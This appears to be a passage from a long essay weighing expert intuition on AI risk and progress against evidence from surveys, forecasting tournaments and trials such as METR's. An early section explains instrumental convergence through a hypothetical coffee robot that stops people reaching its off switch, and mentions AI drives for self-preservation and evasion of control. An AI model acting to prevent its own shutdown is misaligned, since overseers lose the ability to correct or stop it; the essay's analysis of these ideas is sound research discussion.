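Horvath concludes that philosophers' intuitive expertise is "largely a myth". He compares philosophers with chess players. An average international master would beat an average club player about 97% of the time, but no similar gap has appeared between philosophers and laypeople, who often give much the same answers. This similarity is weaker evidence against philosophers' expertise than it looks, because both groups already share ordinary concepts such as knowledge, and if most laypeople judge a case correctly, experts can't be much better.

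Experts can also be as prone to a bias as lay people and still be more accurate. Horvath notes that chess masters show some order effects too, and they still play far better than amateurs. So these experiments don't establish the empirical claim that philosophers' intuitions are no better than anyone else's.

Each side has tried to put the burden of proof on the other. Defenders argue that members of any respectable discipline should be presumed competent, so critics must show that this presumption fails for philosophers. Tobia and colleagues say their results begin to shift the burden to the defenders, who should produce evidence that philosophers are less biased. Horvath and Wiegmann say a direct defence would have to show that expert intuitions differ from lay ones, that they are superior, and that they meet a third condition about how they fit with accepted philosophical views.

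The burden of proof seems to fall on whoever wants to give an intuition extra weight. We can reasonably presume that philosophers know the literature and argue well, but that presumption doesn't automatically extend to their quick verdicts on strange cases. The same applies to AI researchers who simply feel that advanced AI will be safe, or that it will be a disaster.

Theory may still help people improve their intuitions. The Brains Blog's *Forming Impressions* argues that reasoning can shape intuitions, and that experts can improve novices' intuitions by explaining their reasoning. The linguist can do this with the sentence about the racing horse by comparing it to the one about the ridden horse. Anyone who follows the comparison can then judge the first sentence without relying on the linguist's intuition.

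### What AI experts know about the theory of AI danger

One of the central ideas in AI safety theory is *instrumental convergence*, which means that very different goals lead to shared sub-goals. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it once someone has switched it off. So if it plans well enough, it has a reason to stop people from reaching the switch, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. The same is true of a system whose goal is to cure cancer.

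This argument should weaken the common assumption that someone could just turn off an AI if it became dangerous. But it does not show that developers will build systems that pursue goals so single-mindedly, or that people would fail to stop one.

Severin Field surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asking how well they knew this idea and others like it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Invitees needed at least a year's postgraduate experience in a machine-learning role or one peer-reviewed paper. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

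Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but this overstates their ignorance. In the detailed results, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Still, most of these experts knew little about a basic argument for thinking that AI could be catastrophic. An expert's dismissal of that argument deserves little weight if the expert has never encountered it.

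The people who knew least about safety theory tended to be the least worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those who were not. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than from disagreement with it.

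But that last correlation is only −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The safety researchers may be responsible for much of the correlation. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, while academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Most of the safety researchers had come through the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey. There were very few of them, and their averages on all nine statements are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered. If they knew the term well, as one would expect, a rough calculation suggests that they could produce a correlation of about −0.2 on their own, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

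Knowing a term is also a poor measure of understanding the idea. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, more than twice the share who knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, so people with strong views on AI risk may have been more likely to answer.

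### Why the people who know the theory worry more

Suppose that a larger survey confirmed the pattern. Field's explanation would then be one of several.

Knowledge may reveal a real danger. People who understand how viruses mutate may worry more about pandemics than people who don't, and with good reason. The argument about the coffee robot could likewise correct the mistaken belief that a machine would resist being switched off only if someone had given it a survival instinct.

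But people who can explain the dilutions used in homeopathy are probably more likely than average to believe in it, and their knowledge is no evidence that it works. Many of them learned the vocabulary because they already believed. In AI, someone who worries about extinction has more reason to read about it than a colleague who finds the idea silly, and may then take a job in safety research. Temperament could contribute too, as it seems to in the debate over free will.

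The theory might also change the intuition without improving it. Someone who has learned to look for self-preservation may see it whenever a model fails to stop on command, even when the cause is an ordinary bug. The Warsaw students' verdicts on the barn changed after a single semester, and the intuitions of AI researchers who spend years among people with the same theory could change at least as much. A sceptical engineer who has learned to think of AI as ordinary software may likewise mistake real evasion of control for a bug.

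Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by finding out what people believed before they studied the subject. Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, faced a similar problem, because students who choose philosophy tend to have stronger verbal abilities already. Using a dataset that included more than half a million American undergraduates, they adjusted for scores on the SAT, which students take before university. Daily Nous' *Studying Philosophy Makes People Better Thinkers* reports that philosophy majors still did better on the LSAT, the law school entrance test, and on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school, but not on its quantitative part. Philosophy may well improve people's reasoning, then, even if it does little for their snap verdicts. Researchers could similarly ask machine-learning students about AI catastrophe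 before any of them took a safety course, and again afterwards. If those who enrolled were already the most worried and the course barely changed their views, the correlation would come mainly from who chooses to study the theory.

An experiment would be better still. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI, and found no significant effect on their beliefs. But reading for a few minutes is not much like learning a theory, and only 87 people continued into the last part of the survey. Researchers could instead randomly choose half the applicants to a full course to start immediately and make the rest wait. Since both groups would have applied, a difference between them at the end could not come from who had chosen to apply.

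Making people more worried wouldn't show that the course had made them more accurate. To test this, researchers could ask both groups to predict the results of experiments on AI systems that nobody has run yet. These should include experiments where the theory implies trouble, such as giving a system a long task and then trying to interrupt it, and experiments where it doesn't. People who had learned something true would get better at telling which systems would misbehave. If the theory had only made them more suspicious, they would predict misbehaviour more often in both kinds of experiment, and would more often be wrong about systems that behaved well.

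A second course, in which able sceptics taught the best case *against* catastrophe, would also help. If each course moved people towards its teachers' opinion without improving their predictions, outsiders could learn little from an expert's alarm or calm beyond which course the expert had taken.

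## How well AI researchers predict experiments and the effects of AI tools

Researchers have already run tests similar to the one just proposed for safety theory, asking people to predict the results of ordinary machine-learning experiments. AI experts should have skilled intuitions about these experiments if they have them about anything, because this work seems to meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

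### Choosing the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. The researchers saw pairs of research ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of "jailbreaking" (getting a chatbot to break its own rules), and judged which idea had done better on most of the benchmarks, or standard tests, in the paper.

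The 45 pairs covered five topics. Five people judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each, and roughly two thirds of them had published on the topic. The majority verdict was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance.

Wen's team also gives a higher figure of 60%, which counts only the most accurate of the five judges on each topic. But the team picked those judges by their scores on the same pairs. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs, the best score among them would average about 69%, so 60% is no evidence that any of the 25 judges had real skill. The judges agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they shared a view of what works, because each judge's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time.

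The sample was only 45 pairs, so bad luck could have lowered the score. A group that was really right 60% of the time would do this badly about one time in twelve. Wen and colleagues also call these pairs a "challenging" subset. Their own AI system got 64.4% of them right, compared with 77% of the full set of 1,585, so the researchers might have done better on the full set too. Both ideas in every pair had been good enough to appear in a conference paper, so the study did not test how well researchers reject ideas that never get that far, which is a large part of what they use their judgement for.

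Researchers' hunches about methods may have some value, but probably not much when researchers are comparing two credible ideas and have only a written summary to go on.

### Cues that the researchers missed

For the AI system in this study, Wen's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1, or trained it further, on 6,000 earlier pairs and their outcomes. On the 45 pairs, the system gave 29 right answers and the researchers gave 22, a difference that could be due to chance. Chance could not explain the system's 77% score on the full set. The same model had scored 51.9% before the extra training.

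This suggests that the descriptions contain valid cues but the researchers had never learned them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), a later study, supports this. It trained a small model on more than 10,000 pairs. The trained model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a more capable general model without that training.

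The models were given thousands of pairs from across the field, each with the answer. Researchers get most of their practice in a different form. They see many results from their own few lines of work, and they rarely write down a prediction first.

Researchers may also rely on cues that don't work. Wen's team reports that mathematical complexity often misled its judges. However, the team tested this on pairs selected because the more mathematical idea lost, so anyone who usually favours such ideas would do badly on them, even if the preference helps elsewhere. It probably doesn't help much elsewhere either. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), a rule that always picks the more complex of two machine-learning solutions was right on 50.8% of 18,438 pairs, while two AI models scored 61.5% and 58.8%.

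Newer general-purpose models are now fairly good at such predictions without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five of these models how much each of 288 changes would raise or lower a machine-learning system's score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. The 82% can't be compared with the researchers' 48.9%, because the models saw the code and the starting score, and half of the changes were meant to make the system worse. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 94% of the variation in detecting toxic comments, but only 39% in identifying dog breeds. The study had no human forecasters, so it can't show whether experts' accuracy varies as much between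 tasks.

Forecasting an experiment's result is also a different skill from choosing which experiment to run. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six AI models read recent papers and proposed 415 small experiments. The models forecast whether each experiment would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked their proposals by promise. Their forecasts were better than assuming the average success rate every time. But there was no evidence that the experiment a model ranked first was more valuable than the one it wrote first. Background reading didn't measurably improve the forecasts either. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the original paper and the proposals forecast about as well as the copy that had searched the literature.

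### Experts who could see their results

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave human experts much more to work with. They recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and gave them eight problems that each required a long series of experiments. The problems are secret, but a sample one is to choose 500 million tokens (fragments of words) from a pool of about five billion, in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts text as well as possible.

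The expert described an experiment in words, and an AI coder ran it and reported the score. The expert then decided what to try next, until the experiments had used 40 hours on a GPU, the type of chip used to train AI. Twenty AI models attempted the same problems with the same coder and limits.

Jaffe and Sherburn compare models with the expert using a *compute multiplier*. If the expert needs 40 GPU hours to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the data fit anything from a slight lead over the expert to a fourfold one.

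At least two experts attempted each problem, and the expert baseline is the best attempt at each. The experts' results varied widely, so a typical expert would have done worse against Opus 5.5. But the figure of 2.3 makes Opus 5.5's lead look larger than it was. By the end of the 40 hours, its improvement over a crude starting solution was only 1.14 times the best expert's.

GPT-4 could discuss machine learning fluently in 2023, but its multiplier was 0.03, so the best experts were about thirty times as efficient. The strongest experts had one clear advantage over even the newest models. They used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between repeats of the same run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. People tend to learn this kind of caution from being misled by earlier results. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated a run.

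Someone can do well at TasteVal without being good at predicting experiments. If one idea in five works, a researcher who can't tell which will still find about four that work after 20 experiments, and can keep those and drop the rest. Wen's judges had to be right the first time. Success at TasteVal depends more on choosing informative experiments, reading the results properly and giving up on bad ideas early. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores from two AI models on four of the problems, the models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few problems this could be chance. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test the experts without scores.

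Experts did about as well as chance on Wen's pairs but performed competently at TasteVal. These results are compatible if experience teaches researchers to learn from results more than to predict them. However, neither study included laypeople. On Wen's pairs, laypeople would presumably have scored about 50%, much like the experts. At TasteVal, a bright student with the same AI coder might have made no progress or come close to the experts, and until somebody tests this, we can't tell how much of the experts' performance came from their training.

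### Forecasting how much time AI tools save

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a comparison with laypeople. It reports a trial by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools available in early 2025.

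The team also gave a detailed description of the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, and offered them money for accurate forecasts.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Developers, beforehand | 24% less |
| Economists | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

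None of the 54 machine-learning experts forecast a slowdown, and the most pessimistic expected no effect. The economists' average forecast was almost identical to the experts' average. Economists know about productivity, so they aren't typical laypeople, but most of them presumably had no training in AI. The machine-learning experts' training gave them no visible advantage.

However, this evidence covers only one question. The 54 people who made the same mistake had read the same research, so their mistake should count as closer to one error than to 54. It was also understandable, because earlier trials had found time savings of 21% and 56% on simpler tasks.

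The slowdown is less certain than the headlines suggested. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reran the analysis on METR's public data and reproduced the 19% slowdown. But with a method better suited to a sample of 16 people, the 95% interval ran from a 0.2% saving in time to a 42% increase. Measured by total hours instead of the typical task, the increase was 24%. Lijo also calculates that AI could have helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks. But no version of the analysis comes near the 38% saving the experts predicted, so they were badly wrong whether AI slowed these developers down or made no difference.

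The developers understood their own work well enough that their forecasts of how long a task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time it took. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to save the most time. But their estimate of AI's overall effect was 43 percentage points out.

Months of using the tools hardly changed that estimate, probably because a developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it. Developers can learn how long tasks take from five years on a project, because they see each task finish, but they can't learn how much time AI saves unless someone compares work done with and without it.

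Developers don't always overestimate the benefit. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. In the Copilot trial, freelancers completed a simple, self-contained task in 56% less time but estimated the saving at only about 35%. The developers' estimates differed much less between the two trials (20% and 35%) than the measured effects did (a 19% loss and a 56% saving). Two trials aren't many, but people may be reporting roughly what they expect of a useful tool, regardless of how much time it actually saves them.

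### METR's attempts to update the result

AI tools have improved much since early 2025, so the slowdown measured then doesn't show how they affect developers' speed now. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more).

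METR warned that these figures were unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users didn't take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

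Most of these problems would hide time savings, and METR concluded that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding developers up. That is plausible given how much the tools had improved. But METR based this conclusion partly on conversations with the developers, and its first trial is the best reason to distrust developers' estimates of their own speed.

METR's next study consisted entirely of such reports. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said that AI let them do tasks three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Seven people claimed at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. METR was able to look at the public work of two of them and was confident that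 both were exaggerating.

METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may do work that AI helps with less, or they may be overcorrecting for the error in the first trial. METR leans weakly towards a third explanation, that knowing about the error made their estimates more accurate. If so, learning the result of one trial improved their judgement more than extra hours with the tools improved the developers'.

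### Knowing which questions can be answered

Experts who are often wrong can still be useful if they know when they are likely to be right. In *SciPredict* (2026), natural scientists who predicted the results of experiments in their own fields were right only about 20% of the time, no better than AI models (14% to 26%). But their accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they considered infeasible to answer without doing the experiment to about 80% on those they considered clearly feasible. The models were much worse at identifying which of their own answers were likely to be right.

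This need not conflict with Kahneman and Klein's warning that a skilled intuition and a guess feel the same. The scientists were judging the question, and it may be easier to see that a question is unanswerable than to notice that one's own answer is a guess.

We don't know whether AI researchers can also tell when they are guessing. Wen's team recorded which idea the judges chose in each pair and why, but not how confident they were. METR's developers showed a limited form of this ability, since they could tell which tasks AI was more likely to help with. A future study could test researchers for it by adding just one question to each pair, asking whether anyone could tell which idea is better without trying both.

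## How well experts, skilled forecasters and the public predict AI progress

Most of the studies of experiments and AI tools had no lay group. Forecasts about the field as a whole partly fill that gap, because several projects have asked specialists, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions about AI, and the answers to some are now known.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

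In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute spent four months collecting forecasts from 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Nobody can score those long-run forecasts yet, but the institute also asked about nearer events, and by mid-2025 it knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions.

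According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread) and could easily be due to chance.

A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, as wide a gap as between an average performer and someone in the bottom 3%. This doesn't show that laypeople are that much worse at predicting AI, because the figure combines all 38 questions, including those on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The participants also had months to read one another's arguments, whereas the public sample presumably just answered a survey.

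Most superforecasters are also laypeople on these subjects, and they matched the experts. So the public sample's predictions probably suffered more from a lack of practice or effort at forecasting than from a lack of specialist training.

Individual experts and superforecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. Such rules are hard to beat on these questions, and it is easy to do worse. For example, someone who gives a 20% chance to each of ten rare disasters, none of which happens, gets a Brier score of 0.04, while the no-change rule gets a perfect score of 0.

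The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Even so, it did not beat the trend, and the evidence that it beat the no-change rule is weak. A layperson who has no published trend to extend would do well to adopt the median forecast of a group of experts, but needs a specific reason to prefer a single expert's forecast to a published trend.

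### Forecasts of AI benchmarks in 2022

Experts and superforecasters were equally accurate overall, but their accuracy differed on questions about AI. The institute checked how much probability each group had given to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

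| What AI systems achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability. This is some reason to prefer the experts' forecasts of AI capabilities. It is weaker evidence than four separate successes would be, because the same improvement in language models raised all four results, and anyone who had expected those models to improve faster would have done better on all of them.

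AI experts may also owe part of their lead to a general optimism about technology. On climate technology, domain experts again expected more progress than superforecasters did, but there they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. If specialists tend to expect a lot of progress in the technologies they know, AI experts will seem to be better forecasters whenever AI beats expectations, whether or not they know anything that superforecasters don't.

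There is better evidence that AI researchers learn from their mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023 on forecasts of benchmarks such as MATH. AI experts and superforecasters both guessed far too low. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress. Benchmark results that arrive within a year are fast feedback for forecasting, and the researchers seem to have made more use of them. But raising every forecast after a year of surprises would also have helped, so the improvement may not reflect a better understanding of how AI advances.

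### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began its monthly surveys in mid-2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the panel's 339 experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys. Of the 277 who answered the second survey, 157 were economists or worked at policy think tanks.

Computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers made similar predictions, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. Economists and machine-learning experts agreed just as closely in their forecasts before METR's trial. Knowing how the systems work does not seem to change forecasts much, at least among people who follow the subject closely.

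The public expects slower progress than experts do on most questions. In 2025 the panel forecast how AI would score by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems like those a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days on. The median expert forecast 75% and the median member of the public 50%. QbitAI reported in September 2026, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier, whose problems are considerably harder than those in the panel's forecast. The experts were closer than the public, but they also underestimated the pace of progress by years.

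Experts' forecasts for a programming benchmark proved too low sooner. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five where earlier leading models had each solved one. That makes the jump less impressive as a measure of AI progress, but the experts were predicting the score itself.

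News reports often repeated another of the panel's results, that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute has since corrected its wording, because it had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert who is certain that 23% of colleagues will say so may think rapid progress very unlikely, just as a pollster who predicts that a candidate will get 45% of the vote may give that candidate almost no chance of winning.

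The Forecasting Research Institute also asks how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 one of the century, such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their average expectation from 7.50 to 7.89, experts from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public only from 7.18 to 7.25. The institute compared only people who answered both times, so new panellists did not cause the changes. After a year in which AI kept beating forecasts, the gap between superforecasters and experts had narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17.

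### How long a task can AI finish?

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's measure of AI models' time horizons. METR estimates how long each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to each model's results to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 50% or 80% of the time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The panel's median forecasts were for the 80% time horizon.

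| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI manages tasks of eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's forecast for the end of the year was already too low, and the forecasts from experts and skilled forecasters were close to the new record with more than seven months of the year left.

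The forecasts in the two rows are also hard to reconcile. The experts expected the length to more than double in the last eight months of 2026. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes only slightly more than one further doubling, yet they expected that to take until 2030. The public expected it to take more than ten years. A slowdown could explain the difference, and medians from a varied group need not form one consistent view. But many people may have answered each question without considering what their answer implied for the other.

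Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. At the earlier pace, which the article gives as one doubling every four months, a record of 3.1 hours in May would have passed eight hours in about October 2026. If that is roughly what happened, the superforecasters' date was about two years too late, the experts' about four years and the public's about eleven.

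Extrapolating a trend would have given the panel a better forecast than its own judgement did, but only if it had picked the right trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says that task lengths doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, the April record of 1.5 hours would grow to roughly 3.5 hours by the end of the year, almost exactly what the experts and superforecasters predicted. Doubling every four months would give more than six hours. Choosing between the two rates requires judging whether progress has really sped up recently, and expertise might help with that.

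In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the length of tasks that AI models would complete successfully half the time by December. That length was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She raised her median guess to 24 hours in case progress had accelerated, and put only a one-in-five chance on more than about 40 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative. The measurement was very uncertain (the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours), but because she had written down a range, she could see within two months that it was probably too low.

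All these forecasts concern a narrow kind of skill. METR (2026) warns that task lengths for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. According to Newsroom America, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Long tasks are also hard to measure. In January, METR (2026) doubled its number of tasks that take eight hours or more, but still had only 31 among 228. Even perfect predictions of this measure would not show that experts can predict when AI will take over a profession.

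### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize proof

In August and September 2025, experts, superforecasters and the public estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts' median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and that the other two groups gave largely similar answers.

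About fourteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, found with the company's AI, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI, reported the proof. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

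None of the three groups expected this. The 20% forecast was not absurd, since events with that probability happen one time in five, and a quarter of the experts had put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more. But the surprise was in the same direction as those on the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the programming benchmark.

Some of the people with the most relevant knowledge were among the most dismissive. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president had said, "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. One of the panel's domain experts wrote that current AI could not do such creative mathematical work at all. Mathematicians know best how hard these problems are for mathematicians, but they had much less experience of how quickly AI was improving, which mattered more for predicting the date.

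The official score will depend on the Clay Institute's rules for accepting a solution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* interviews Dan Mayland, who works on the panel. He noticed that the Clay Institute accepts a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. For a problem to count by 2027, someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, so he put the chance at 2%. He put it at 40% for 2030, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

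If the Clay Institute accepts the Riemann proof by the end of 2030, Mayland's Brier score on that question will be 0.36, compared with 0.63 for the median expert, who said 20.4%. He will also do better on the 2027 question, where the formal answer is almost certain to be no. He made both forecasts by reading the rules and deciding how far to believe an executive with a stake in the answer, which required no mathematics. The experts' median of 10% for 2027 suggests that many of them missed or ignored the two-year rule.

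### Grace and colleagues' surveys of AI researchers

The forecasts in the largest surveys of AI researchers extend much further into the future. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI venues. They received 738 responses in 2022 (a 17% response rate) and 2,778 in October 2023 (15%). Most of their questions concerned capability, though they also asked about extinction.

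One question was when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each respondent gave three years, each paired with a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% at 2060 in the 2022 survey and at 2047 in the 2023 survey. Between 2016 and 2022, that date had moved by only one year.

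Other respondents, chosen at random, forecast when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. On average, they gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, nearly 70 years after the date for tasks, even though machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. In 2022, the date for occupations had been 2164.

Katja Grace's team does not know what caused the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but only a severe disruption could account for a 70-year gap. The order of the questions is a likelier cause. Before giving a date for all jobs, respondents gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest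 jobs to automate will naturally give a later date for all jobs.

The question format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The rest gave the chance for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. Respondents who named years put a 50% chance of AI doing every task 17 years ahead, while those who gave chances put it 34 years ahead.

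As a group, the researchers gave different dates depending on how the question was worded, whereas someone with a settled view of when machines will overtake people would give roughly the same date each time. Their answers look like estimates made up on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. This is unsurprising, since only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI will become smarter than people. A researcher's date for human-level AI is therefore usually closer to a snap judgement than to the result of years of study, and nobody has had feedback on predictions in this area.

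These framing effects are a reason to treat the experts' dates loosely, but not to prefer laypeople's dates, because the survey had no lay group and a framing effect doesn't rule out skill. Still, a headline such as "AI experts expect human-level AI by 2047" reports only one of several answers that the same population would have given to different questions. Changing the question format doubles the predicted wait, and asking about jobs instead of tasks nearly quadruples it.

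Comparisons that keep the wording fixed are more informative. Both forecast dates moved much earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which suggests that researchers really did change their minds in the year after ChatGPT's release. (The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but respondents from the original two gave very similar answers.) A shift of 13 years in little more than a year also suggests that the earlier forecast had little solid basis.

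*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey in the series, noted that its shorter-range forecasts would eventually test the experts' reliability. It also gave a reason for hope: progress in many technologies has been regular enough for experts to extrapolate. The researchers surveyed in 2023 were wrong about mathematics, at least. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem, which put the mathematics in about 2043 at the earliest. AI had done both mathematical tasks by November 2026.

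### AI forecasters

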